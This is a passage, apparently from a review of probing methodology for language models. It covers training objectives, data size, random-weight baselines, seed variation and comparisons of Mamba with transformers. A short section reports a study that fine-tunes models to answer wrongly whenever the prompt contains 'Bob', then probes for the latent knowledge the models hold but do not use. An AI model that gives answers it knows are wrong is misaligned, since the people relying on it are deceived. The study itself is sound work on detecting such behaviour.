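In "The ___ purred", knowing that "cat" is likely helps a model predict the masked word's first character or character code. Both objectives are therefore still forms of word prediction, although the character code contains at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information. The experiment shows that a model does not need the full identity of the masked word to score well on these probes, but predicting words from context may still be necessary, because both objectives reward it.

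Only the random classes remove the reward, and the 12-layer model scored 9.2 points lower with them than with masked-word prediction. The gap was only 1.9 points with eight layers and 1.5 with four. A researcher who tested only the smaller models might have concluded that the objective hardly matters.

It is unclear why the largest model suffered most. It was trained with smaller batches and for more steps than the others, so depth was not the only difference between sizes. One bad training run could also have produced the drop. Alajrami and Aletras report small standard deviations over three runs, but they don't say whether each run repeated the pretraining or only the probing.

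Even the 12-layer model with random classes scored above an untrained BERT, which averaged 58.2 on the same tasks in an earlier study by Jawahar and colleagues. The two studies may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only approximate. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the model learned which words tend to occur together. This is possible, but it is not obvious why training on random classes would lead to that.

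The objectives made little difference on some tasks and a lot on others. For the 12-layer models:

| Probing task | Masked word | Shuffled and replaced | First character | Code sum | Random class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the subject singular or plural? | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 |
| Have two neighbouring words been swapped? | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Has a noun or verb been replaced? | 61.7 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |

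The model trained to spot misplaced words was best at detecting swapped adjacent words. The model trained on masked-word prediction was best at detecting a replaced noun or verb, which requires judging whether a particular word fits its context. As in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the objective mattered most where it resembled the probing task. Masked-word prediction therefore contributes something to this kind of knowledge, but whether the subject was singular or plural was just as easy to extract from models trained with much cruder objectives.

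The gap between objectives was wider after fine-tuning on a set of standard language-understanding tasks, so similar probe scores did not mean that the models were equally useful. The 12-layer model trained on masked words averaged 79.8 and the one trained on code sums averaged 75.2, although their average probe scores differed by only 0.3.

Alajrami and Aletras propose that training data and model size may matter more than the objective. Their results provide some evidence about size, since masked-word prediction gained 3.1 points between four and 12 layers. Every model trained on the same text, so the results provide no evidence about data.

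### How much text a model needs

In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) changed the amount of training text instead. They probed twelve RoBERTa models, three trained on each of four datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They also probed the public base version of RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and three copies with random weights.

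For each of ten probing tasks, they rescaled the scores so that the worst model got 0 and the best got 1, then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores against the logarithm of the number of words. They also tested the models without probes, on BLiMP and SuperGLUE. BLiMP is a grammar benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model is right about a pair if it assigns a higher likelihood to the grammatical sentence. They fine-tuned the models for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

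| Ability | How it grew with the amount of text |
|---|---|
| Syntax, by probe | 90 percent of the improvement by about 10 million words |
| All ten probing tasks | 90 percent by under 20 million |
| Semantics, by probe | Still rising slightly after 100 million |
| Common sense, by probe | Little change until 1 billion, then a clear rise by 30 billion |
| Agreement, on BLiMP | Nearly all between 1 and 10 million |
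| Questions and similar long-distance links, on BLiMP | 90 percent between 1 and 100 million |
| SuperGLUE | Fastest after 1 billion for most tasks, and mostly still rising at 30 billion |

The common-sense task is to work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar doesn't settle it. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know that a trophy that is too big won't fit to see that "it" is the trophy. On BLiMP as a whole, models trained on 100 million words were within 9 points of human accuracy, and training on the remaining text raised accuracy by only 6 points.

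The findings on syntax suggest that a probing result about RoBERTa's grammar would probably hold for versions trained on much less text. Zhang and colleagues cite other studies that support this. In one, GPT-2 trained on 42 million words did roughly as well on a syntax benchmark as a similar model trained on 100 times as much text. But a model that has made "90 percent of the improvement" can still fall short by enough to matter in comparisons. If an untrained model scores 60 and the best one scores 95, that model scores 91.5, and the remaining 3.5 points are more than the difference between many of the architectures that researchers have compared.

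The finding on common sense is less secure, because the models differed in more than the amount of training text. The rise comes between 1 billion and 30 billion words, but a different group trained the 30-billion-word RoBERTa, and added news and web pages to the books and Wikipedia used for the smaller models. Its better score could be due to the amount of text, the kind of text or other differences in training. The common-sense task was also noisier than the others, and the probes failed to learn it when Zhang and colleagues measured description length.

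At the small-data end of the curve, the model's size changes along with the amount of data. *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021) examines models from the same collection and reports that the 1-million-word model has a smaller architecture and did markedly worse on part-of-speech tagging, parsing and recognising paraphrases. Some of the steep early growth may therefore come from the increase in network size. Scores on tests of particular grammatical constructions also varied considerably between models trained on the same amount of text.

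The recipes also differed in tuning. The group that trained the models tried 25 hyperparameter combinations at each of the three smaller amounts of text and ten at 1 billion words, then released the three models at each amount that best predicted held-out text. Tuning each amount separately avoids putting one at a disadvantage through an unsuitable learning rate. But the three models at each amount differ in hyperparameters as well as seeds, so the spread between them does not measure seed variation.

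Training length may explain a disagreement about the later part of the curve. Raffel and colleagues found in 2020 that models trained on about 500 million words did as well on SuperGLUE and similar tasks as models trained on 34 billion. They trained every model for the same number of steps, repeating the smaller datasets many times. Zhang and colleagues studied models that stopped training early, once they no longer improved. They point out that the architecture and objective also differed, but suggest that, within limits, the number of steps may matter more than the number of distinct words.

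A model can also need more text to rely on a feature than to encode it. Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa learned to extract many linguistic features from little text but needed orders of magnitude more before it preferred them to superficial cues. Zhang and colleagues later thought description length might capture this difference and expected it to keep improving for longer than accuracy, but they found no clear difference between the two learning curves. They caution that their measure mostly followed the probe's errors, so it may not have separated how much information was present from how easy it was to extract.

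### Training on scrambled sentences

Researchers can also keep the amount of text the same and damage its structure. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict masked words in sentences whose words they had randomly shuffled to varying degrees. "The dog chased the ball" might become "ball the chased dog the", which still shows that dogs, balls and chasing go together, but not who chased what.

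Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked-word models succeed mostly because they learn complex statistics about which words occur together, which give them a useful starting point for fine-tuning. If the models had succeeded by working out the syntax of their training sentences, removing most of the evidence for that syntax should have ruined their performance.

This conclusion is about what the standard tests require. A model can learn about word order while being fine-tuned on normal sentences, so its final score does not show what it knew before. A good score after training on scrambled text also does not imply that models trained on normal text ignore word order. They may learn a lot about syntax that the tests do not require, which is why Sinha and colleagues call for harder tasks and probes.

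A model trained on scrambled sentences is a useful baseline for probing. If a probe scores as well on it as on a matched model trained on normal sentences, the score is no evidence that the model trained on normal sentences learned syntax from word order. However, Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy trained on scrambled text and found that scrambling does affect some probes.

### A property the task has no use for

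A network can also encode a property that its training gave it no reason to learn. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021) using control datasets. As Belinkov explains in his review, they changed the training dataset so that every example had the same value of the property z. The property then couldn't help the model tell one answer from another, but probes could still learn to predict it.

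Suppose a model learns to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using training sentences that are all in the past tense. Researchers then probe it for tense using past and present tense sentences. If the probe succeeds, the usual explanation, that the model learned tense because its task required it, must be wrong.

This can happen because training rewards a network for keeping useful information but often doesn't penalise it for keeping the rest. "Walk" and "walked" are different inputs, and even random weights will usually pass on some of the difference. In Jawahar and colleagues' study, a probe on untrained BERT predicted tense with 63.8 percent accuracy and sentence length with 92.5 percent.

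The control datasets show that finding z with a probe isn't enough to conclude that the model learned z because z helps with its task. The probe result is still evidence that the model encodes z, and the task's use for z may sometimes contribute to that encoding. A researcher could estimate this contribution by training one model on normal data and another on an equally large control dataset, then taking the difference between their probe scores.

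A property that networks encode incidentally may appear in many models, whatever their objective. A probing result for that property can then generalise widely without revealing much about any of the training procedures. This may partly explain why the scores for subject number were similar under four of BERT's training objectives, although the lower score with random classes suggests that training contributed too.

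### Grammar scores that change sign between seeds

Most of these experiments used one or a few training runs per condition and models that are small by current standards. Recent work on *pre-pretraining*, which means training a model briefly on artificial sequences before it sees any language, is much larger, and one study checks its results across random seeds. One popular kind of sequence interleaves several types of bracket, each opened and later closed, as in "( [ ( ] ) )". Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training on these sequences first made later training on text more efficient and improved grammar scores. They proposed that the model learns about nested structure from the brackets and can then apply it to language.

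Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with matched models in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Their main experiments used one architecture at three sizes, from 500 million to 3 billion parameters, and four mixtures of training text. For each combination of size and mixture, they trained three models. The first trained only on text, for 10,000 steps. The second started from the same random weights and trained on brackets for 500 steps before the same training on text. The third trained on ordinary text for the extra 500 steps, to test whether any benefit came from longer training alone.

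The brackets improved the average score on ten tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions, in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and text. Extra ordinary text made little difference. On BLiMP, the bracket models did better in nine combinations, but only one had an average gain larger than its standard deviation across checkpoints from the second half of training.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated one comparison, at 3 billion parameters, with two more seeds. Each new seed changed the initial weights and the order of the text. The table gives the change due to the brackets, in percentage points.

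| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten tasks | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |

The sign of the effect on grammar depends on the seed. Treating the three differences as a sample gives a 95 percent interval of about −1.3 to 1.7 points for grammar and about 1.5 to 2.1 points for the ten tasks. A single pair of runs that differed only in the brackets was not enough to settle the question about grammar, although such pairs gave a consistent answer for the ten tasks.

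The results also depended on the choice of checkpoint. In half of the 12 combinations, the effect on BLiMP at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign from the average over the second half of training. In one, the effect was a gain of 2.9 points at the last checkpoint but a loss of 0.3 on average. In a longer run on 100 billion tokens of web text, the bracket model was 0.7 points behind on BLiMP at 84 billion tokens and 15.5 points behind at the end, though it finished 1.6 points ahead on the ten tasks. The longer run was not repeated with other seeds.

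However, some effects on grammar may be consistent across seeds even though the sign of the overall change is not. BLiMP groups its sentence pairs into 12 categories, and in eight of them the change had the same sign for all three seeds. If the signs were random and independent, about three would be expected. Scores for reflexives and other words that must agree with an earlier noun rose by 2.9, 7.9 and 4.7 points, while those for ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in, fell by 2.3, 1.9 and 1.3. Some of the other changes were tiny, and categories within one model are not independent, so this evidence is only suggestive. Consistent gains and losses may cancel out in the average, so that its sign depends on noisier categories such as quantifiers (e.g. "more than two"), where the change ranged from −8.7 to +3.9 points.

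Yamaguchi and colleagues think the brackets teach models to retrieve information from earlier in a text. Two other kinds of artificial sequence that require finding a particular earlier position helped about as much, and one of them has no nested structure. A task that required only remembering which symbols had appeared lowered the average by 7.2 points. Their direct test of retrieval is weaker evidence for this explanation, because scores improved for two of the three seeds and got slightly worse for the other.

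All of these scores measure the models' predictions, and Yamaguchi and colleagues trained no probes. Syntactic information could be equally easy to extract from both kinds of model, or the brackets could have changed where that information is stored without affecting BLiMP much. The checkpoints are public, so researchers could probe both versions for each seed and check whether probe scores are steadier than the grammar scores.

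## Isolating the architecture with untrained networks and matched training

Changing the training text or objective while keeping the architecture fixed shows how much a probing result depends on training. To find out how much it depends on the architecture, researchers have probed networks that still have their random initial weights, or trained different architectures on the same data and compared them.

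### Why probes succeed on random weights

An untrained network has learned nothing, so one might expect a probe on it to do no better than guessing. But random weights preserve much of the input. Consider a simplified recurrent network whose activation at word t is

h_t = W x_t + U h_{t−1}

where x_t is the word's vector and W and U are random matrices. Writing out the earlier activations gives

h_t = W x_t + U W x_{t−1} + U² W x_{t−2} + …

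Each word adds its own random vector to the activation, and this vector depends on how far back the word was. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors are almost at right angles (their cosine is typically around 0.03), so a probe can tell the contributions of nearby words apart. Real recurrent networks add nonlinear steps, and an untrained transformer combines words differently, but their activations also depend on the current word and its context.

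A probe can use this to tag words. If "light" is labelled as an adjective in "the light rain", the probe can memorise that "light" is an adjective when it appears between "the" and "rain".

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this explanation with LSTMs, the type of recurrent network used in ELMo. They trained LSTMs with several objectives and left two others with random weights. They then used small neural networks to probe all of them for part of speech and CCG supertags, and repeated the probing with 10 percent and 1 percent of the labelled sentences. In the table, the word-only baseline gives each word its most frequent tag, and the other columns show results for the best layer.

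| Property and share of labelled data | Word only | Untrained | Best trained | Trained minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 | 3.3 |
| Part of speech, 10 percent | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 5.6 |
| Part of speech, 1 percent | 81.8 | 79.1 | 94.8 | 15.7 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 7.7 |
| Supertags, 10 percent | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags, 1 percent | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

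The untrained network came within 3.3 points of the best trained one on part-of-speech tagging when the probe had plenty of labels. It fell below the word-only baseline when labels were few, because the probe had seen too few combinations of words to memorise their tags. Zhang and Bowman also trained probes to identify the neighbouring words. The untrained LSTMs did better at this than every trained one, so better information about neighbouring words cannot explain why the trained networks were better at tagging.

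Some differences between networks came from their architecture alone. The best left-to-right language model scored 84.9 on supertags with all the labels, slightly below the untrained bidirectional network. For this property, access to the words on the right helped about as much as training on 15 million sentences or more.

Part-of-speech accuracy in the untrained LSTMs was also higher in the first layer than in the second (93.7 against 90.5). Zhang and Bowman suggest that the architecture, and not necessarily the training task, may explain why part of speech is easier to read from the lower layer of many trained LSTMs. The architecture could also explain Liu and colleagues' finding that the first recurrent layer is the most transferable. But training can remove the pattern. In the best bidirectional language model, accuracy was 0.2 points higher in the second layer.

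### Random sentence encoders

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, made a similar comparison for sentence vectors. They combined pretrained word vectors using random weights, so their networks were only partly untrained. One method applied a random projection to each word vector and pooled the results, ignoring word order. The others were an LSTM and an echo state network, a recurrent network whose random weights make the influence of earlier words fade.

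On ten tasks, such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases, the best random method for each task averaged only 1.7 points below InferSent, an LSTM trained on labelled sentence pairs. The same random methods averaged 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but was disadvantaged by its older word vectors.

The random methods did worse on some probing tasks than on others:

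| Probing task | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a word in the sentence | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Singular or plural subject | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
| Detecting swapped neighbouring words | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Detecting swapped clauses | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

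The three random methods used the same word vectors and produced sentence vectors of the same length, so their scores give a rough idea of what recurrence adds without training. The random projection detected swapped neighbouring words only at chance level because it ignores word order. Both recurrent networks did better, and the echo state network beat InferSent. Its lead over the random LSTM may come from extra tuning rather than a better design, since Wieting and Kiela tuned more settings for it.

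Width also affects probe scores. Pooling the original word vectors, which have 300 numbers, gave 87.5 percent on the task of naming a word. Randomly projecting them to 4,096 numbers before pooling raised this to 97.1 percent, although neither method involves training on sentences or represents word order. The wider of two architectures could therefore score higher on a probe simply because it is wider. Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same dimension.

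### What subtracting the baseline measures

Belinkov advises interpreting scores on trained networks against such baselines. The trained score minus the untrained score estimates how much training made a property easier to extract, for one architecture, one probe and one probing dataset. In Zhang and Bowman's experiment, this difference ranged from 3.3 to 15.7 points for part of speech, depending only on the number of labels. The untrained score minus the word-only score was 3.8 points with all the labels and −2.7 with 1 percent of them. Because even the sign of this second difference depends on the probing dataset, it does not reliably measure what the architecture contributes.

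Researchers can also make an untrained network in more than one way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) compared several, using sparse autoencoders instead of probes. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. To check whether a feature is interpretable, a language model writes an explanation of when the feature is active, and a model then uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active in new text.

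Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, explanations of the features predicted when they activated about equally well for random and trained models. The predictions were near chance only in a control that gave a token a new random vector each time it appeared. Features can therefore score well even if the network has learned nothing, as long as it preserves information about which token is present.

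Some of the random copies had Pythia's actual initial weights. For others, Heap and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. On several measures, the copies with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights. If so, subtracting the initial network's score from the trained model's leaves a difference that includes the effect of that change in size, while subtracting a redrawn network's score mostly leaves the effect of how training arranged the weights.

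The choice of measure also mattered. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random ones they still responded to only one or a few. The gap in explanation scores was wider in the smallest model than in larger ones, so a baseline from a small model may not apply to a large one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a faulty analysis found apparent activity in a dead salmon. It argues that researchers should treat interpretability claims as statistical and causal inferences, and that a record of a network's computation often fits more than one explanation. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that a probe's score depends on training, but it can't rule out a shortcut in the probing dataset, because training may also make the shortcut easier to extract.

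### How an architecture affects learning

Subtracting the untrained baseline can also hide effects of the architecture that appear only during training. For example, previous-token heads formed early in training in every seed that Trott examined. The attention mechanism allows training to produce these heads, and a different architecture might learn the same thing more slowly or in another way. A researcher who subtracted an untrained baseline would still attribute the heads entirely to training.

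Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found evidence that the features that are easy to extract from an untrained network influence what it learns. They studied two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, using images they made of shapes with different textures and colours. Before training, linear probes on both networks were most accurate for colour, then shape, then texture.

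They then trained the networks on labels that two features predicted equally well. For instance, all triangles might be red and all squares blue, so a network could use either colour or shape. Both networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, and in each case the favoured feature had been easier to extract before training. In some layers of AlexNet, shape became harder to extract than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

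Subtracting the untrained network's scores from the trained network's would be misleading here. Colour was already perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet, so its score there could not rise, even if training relied on colour. The difference for shape was negative in the same layer. We could not tell from either difference that the networks' initial preference for colour may have determined what they learned.

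This suggests that initial decodability influences learning, but the evidence comes from only three features and two pairings. Colour is also directly present in the pixel values, so the order may reflect the images as much as the networks. Both networks had the same order, but they differed in how much a probe could extract before training. On images of large letters made of small ones, probes identified either letter with over 60 percent accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but only about 25 percent from ResNet-50.

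### Probing transformers and newer recurrent networks

Researchers have to compare trained models to find out how architectures differ after learning. Liu and colleagues compared matched recurrent and transformer versions of ELMo and found them almost equal on part of speech. More recent studies compare transformers with Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs that predict text about as well as transformers of equal size. A transformer can access every earlier token, while Mamba and RWKV compress the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Mamba also has a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it.

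Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested whether methods developed for transformers also work on recurrent networks. One method reads out latent knowledge, which is information that a model has but does not use in its answer. They compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters with BTLM, a transformer with 3 billion, both pretrained on the SlimPajama dataset.

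Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both models on eleven tasks with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors if it contained "Bob". They then trained linear probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard questions with "Bob".

Six kinds of linear probe had average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. (The paper's summary gives 0.52 for one of the BTLM probes, but that probe's scores on the eleven tasks average 0.71.) The probes worked on both architectures, though far from perfectly.

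Mamba scored higher than BTLM with all six kinds of probe, but this is weak evidence that latent knowledge is easier to extract from recurrent networks. With logistic regression, Mamba averaged 0.76 and BTLM 0.69, and almost half of this gap came from multiplication, where Mamba scored 0.83 and BTLM 0.48. With a probe based on the difference between class averages, the two models were almost equal on multiplication (0.87 and 0.85). When Paulo and colleagues used the same kinds of probe to detect whether a model was in its "Bob" mode, BTLM scored higher with all six. There was also only one checkpoint of each architecture, so seed differences could account for gaps of this size.

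They tested the tuned lens on RWKV, though they did not test RWKV for latent knowledge. The tuned lens is a set of probes that predict the model's final output from each layer. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a vector b, then treats Ah + b, where h is the layer's activation, as if it had come from the last layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth.

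At the same relative depth, the lens was less accurate for Mamba than for RWKV and Pythia, although all of these models were trained on the same data, the Pile. Paulo and colleagues suspect that this is because Mamba uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into predictions, while the other models use two. With a single matrix, the lens in early layers tends to predict the token the model has just read. Using one matrix instead of two has little to do with recurrence. Comparing released models cannot test this explanation, but training a Mamba model with separate matrices would.

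Paulo and colleagues also steered the models by adding a direction to their activations. The effect was strongest in the middle layers of every model but somewhat smaller in Mamba than in BTLM for many behaviours.

### Comparing features across architectures

A probe finds only the properties that researchers choose to look for. Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Towards Universality*, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare many features of Mamba and Pythia at once. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

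This correlation averaged 0.74, but two different sparse autoencoders may not find the same features even in a single model, so the number needs something to compare it with. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with less and less difference between the models:

| Compared with the features of the original Pythia model | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New sparse autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |
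| Another Pythia model with a new seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture as well as the seed lowered the average by only 0.02. The matching features also tended to be at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

The difference may be larger than it appears. Mamba had twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features, which makes a high correlation by chance more likely, although Wang and colleagues report that searching from Mamba to Pythia did not change their conclusion. The features with the highest correlations were also mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, like those Heap and colleagues found in random networks. Comparing an untrained Pythia with an untrained Mamba would show how much of the 0.74 is due to features like these.

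In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) used ten million tokens and also found no systematic difference between Mamba and Pythia features. The Mamba model had 130 million parameters and the Pythia model had 70 million. Nagaraj calls the support for universal features preliminary.

Two architectures may do the same job in different places. Wang and colleagues studied induction, in which a model predicts B after A because B followed A earlier in the text. A transformer does this with a previous-token head and a second attention head. In Mamba, the short convolution combines A and B, mainly in layer 17, and writes the information into the state one position after B. A researcher who looked for this information in Mamba's state at B could miss it and wrongly conclude that only transformers keep it.

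### What the studies did not match

The studies by Paulo, Wang and Hermann control for training data better than a comparison of BERT and GPT-2 does. But the models they compare still differ in other ways, any of which could affect a probe's results.

| Comparison | Parameters | Tokeniser | Optimiser tuning | Loss reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba and BTLM (Paulo and colleagues) | 2.8 and 3 billion | No match reported | Separate recipes | No match reported |
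| Mamba and Pythia (Wang and colleagues) | 130 and 160 million | Same | Separate recipes | No match reported |
| AlexNet and ResNet-50 (Hermann and Lampinen) | Different designs and sizes | Not applicable | Same settings for both | Best validation checkpoint of each |

Hermann and Lampinen's shared optimiser settings may still have suited one network better than the other.

Equal size is ambiguous for some newer designs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so researchers can match either the total number of parameters or the number used per token. Diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in or correcting it, usually differ from left-to-right transformers in training objective as well as architecture, so comparing the two raises the same problem as comparing BERT with GPT-2.

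### Equal compute or equal loss

Two architectures trained on the same text rarely learn at the same speed, so researchers have to decide when to compare them. They can give both the same amount of computation, or compare them when both predict text equally well, that is, at equal loss. The choice can reverse the result. Suppose architectures A and B have these losses and probe accuracies during training:

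| Units of compute | Loss of A | Probe on A | Loss of B | Probe on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 82 | 3.2 | 85 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 86 | 3.0 | 88 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 90 | 2.8 | 91 |

At equal compute, B is always ahead, by one to three points. At a loss of 3.0, however, A scores 90 and B scores 88, and A is also ahead at a loss of 3.2. B is the better choice for someone with a fixed amount of compute who wants the property to be easy to extract. But B's advantage comes from learning to predict text faster, and among models that predict equally well, the property is easier to extract from A.

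Matching by loss has the drawback of comparing the models at different stages of training. B reaches a loss of 3.0 after half as much training as A, perhaps while its learning rate is still high, which could affect the probe. Loss per token also cannot be compared across tokenisers. A model with a loss of 2.8 per four-character token has a loss of 0.70 per character. One with a loss of 3.3 per five-character token has a loss of 0.66 per character, so it is the better predictor despite its higher loss per token.

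Equal loss does not imply equal abilities either. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) writes that models like Mamba often reach a lower loss early in training because they memorise quickly, yet do poorly on complex reasoning. Matching them with transformers on loss at that point would pair models with different abilities. Such a difference could be what a probing study is meant to find, but a single pair of checkpoints would not show whether it persists. Researchers who save checkpoints throughout training can plot probe scores against both compute and loss with little extra work.

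Matching models on compute also leaves some choices open. The compute needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, while for a recurrent network it grows in proportion to the length. The number of training steps a recurrent network gets for the same compute therefore depends on the length of the training texts.

### Seed noise and synthetic tasks

Even a well-matched comparison can fail to isolate the architecture's effect if that effect is smaller than the variation between seeds. Allen-Zhu examined models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic work on architectures. Changing the initial weights or the order of the data could move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while papers often report gains of around 2 points for new architectures.

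Suppose benchmark accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. Two runs of the same architecture would then differ by more than two points about 16 percent of the time. A researcher would need about 16 runs of each architecture to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of one point. Few groups can afford that many runs at 1.3 billion parameters. Probe scores for easily decoded properties may vary less than benchmark accuracy.

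Allen-Zhu's solution is to train models on artificial tasks that each require one skill. In one, the model sees a scrambled list of links, such as "a leads to c" and "c leads to f", and has to name the item several links after a given one without writing down the steps. Another tests how many facts from invented biographies a model can store. These tasks can supply unlimited examples, and they can teach small models skills that the models do not pick up from ordinary text. Every 1.3-billion-parameter model that Allen-Zhu trained on ordinary text failed at reasoning that required even two steps.

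On these tasks, recurrent and similar models could store about 40 percent more knowledge, while transformers could follow chains of reasoning two to four times as long. Differences this large are much easier to distinguish from seed noise than a two-point difference on a benchmark.

The main weakness of this approach is that the choice of tasks affects which architecture looks better. Allen-Zhu chose to leave out some skills, including copying, which is too easy to reveal differences between architectures, and handling texts longer than those in training, which is too sensitive to the random seed. Success on invented links also might not predict how a model handles language. Allen-Zhu reports that several trends were the same in models trained on ordinary text, and that early results with up to 8 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens agree with them. This supports the approach for those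 trends, but not necessarily for a new task.

The experiments measured performance, not probe scores. Synthetic tasks could still be useful for probing because researchers know every intermediate step of the correct solution. They could probe each layer for the item one link along, then two links along, and compare architectures using exact labels.

Allen-Zhu's experiments also isolate parts of an architecture. Removing the short convolution from Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, lowered its performance to that of a simpler design called gated linear attention. Gated linear attention outperformed Mamba2 when given layers that mix neighbouring tokens. Much of the apparent advantage of Mamba2's recurrent state may therefore come from a small component that can be added to almost any network, including a transformer. A difference in probe scores between Mamba and a transformer could also come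 from the convolution, and researchers would have to train both models with and without it to find out.

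## Comparing many released models

Few groups can afford to train matched models at the size of current ones, so most comparisons use models that others have released. Researchers apply the same probe, labelled data and scoring method to each model, then look for what the models have in common, or for a characteristic, such as size, that predicts how their scores differ. The design is observational because researchers choose which models to include but do not control how they were trained.

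One well-known claim about BERT's layers has been through several rounds of this.

### A language-processing pipeline in BERT

Before neural networks became standard, language software typically worked in stages. One program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the grammar, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles) and decided which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow the same order, with information for earlier stages in lower layers.

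They located each property in two ways. The first uses a probe on a weighted mixture of all the layers, as in PolyPythias. If the learned weights s_l sum to 1, the property's centre of gravity is the weighted average of the layer numbers, Σ l × s_l. The second trains a series of probes, starting with layer 0 alone, then layers 0 and 1, and so on. If adding layer l raises the score by Δ_l, the expected layer is Σ l × Δ_l / Σ Δ_l.

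The expected layer and the mixing weights can disagree. Suppose a probe scores 80 using layer 0, 90 when layer 1 is added, and 92 when layer 6 is added, with no gain from the layers between. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 6 × 2)/12, or about 1.8, because most of the improvement comes from adding layer 1. The mixing weights could still be largest at layer 6 if the property is clearest there. "Syntax comes before semantics" can therefore mean that a probe can find syntax earlier, or that syntax is clearest at a lower layer.

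Both measures are averages over a whole dataset. Tenney and colleagues also found that BERT often does not follow this order on individual sentences, revising an early decision when later layers resolve an ambiguity.

They studied only BERT, but others had already found a similar pattern in recurrent networks. In 2018, Blevins and colleagues found part of speech in lower layers than more distant grammatical relations, and Peters and colleagues found that ELMo's first layer was better for identifying part of speech and its second for word senses.

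In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the probing evidence on BERT itself and concluded that it did not establish separate stages. Their own probe, which also took account of a token's position and of random seeds, found stronger regularities than those based on layers alone. If they are right, the pipeline claim is doubtful for BERT, even before it is extended to other transformers.

### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

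Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, changed both the model and the measure. They compared the 12-layer base versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet predicts the tokens of a sentence in a shuffled order, so it learns to use context from both sides. ELECTRA learns to detect which tokens another network has replaced.

Fayyaz and colleagues changed the measure because the weight a probe gives a layer can reflect the length of the layer's vectors rather than the information in them. In XLNet, the vectors in layer 0 are much shorter than those in later layers. If they were a twentieth as long, a probe on a mixture of layers would have to give layer 0 twenty times the weight for it to contribute equally. Toshniwal and colleagues concluded from such weights in 2020 that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference, but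 Fayyaz and colleagues think this may be mistaken. BERT's vectors have similar lengths in every layer, so studying BERT alone probably wouldn't have exposed the problem.

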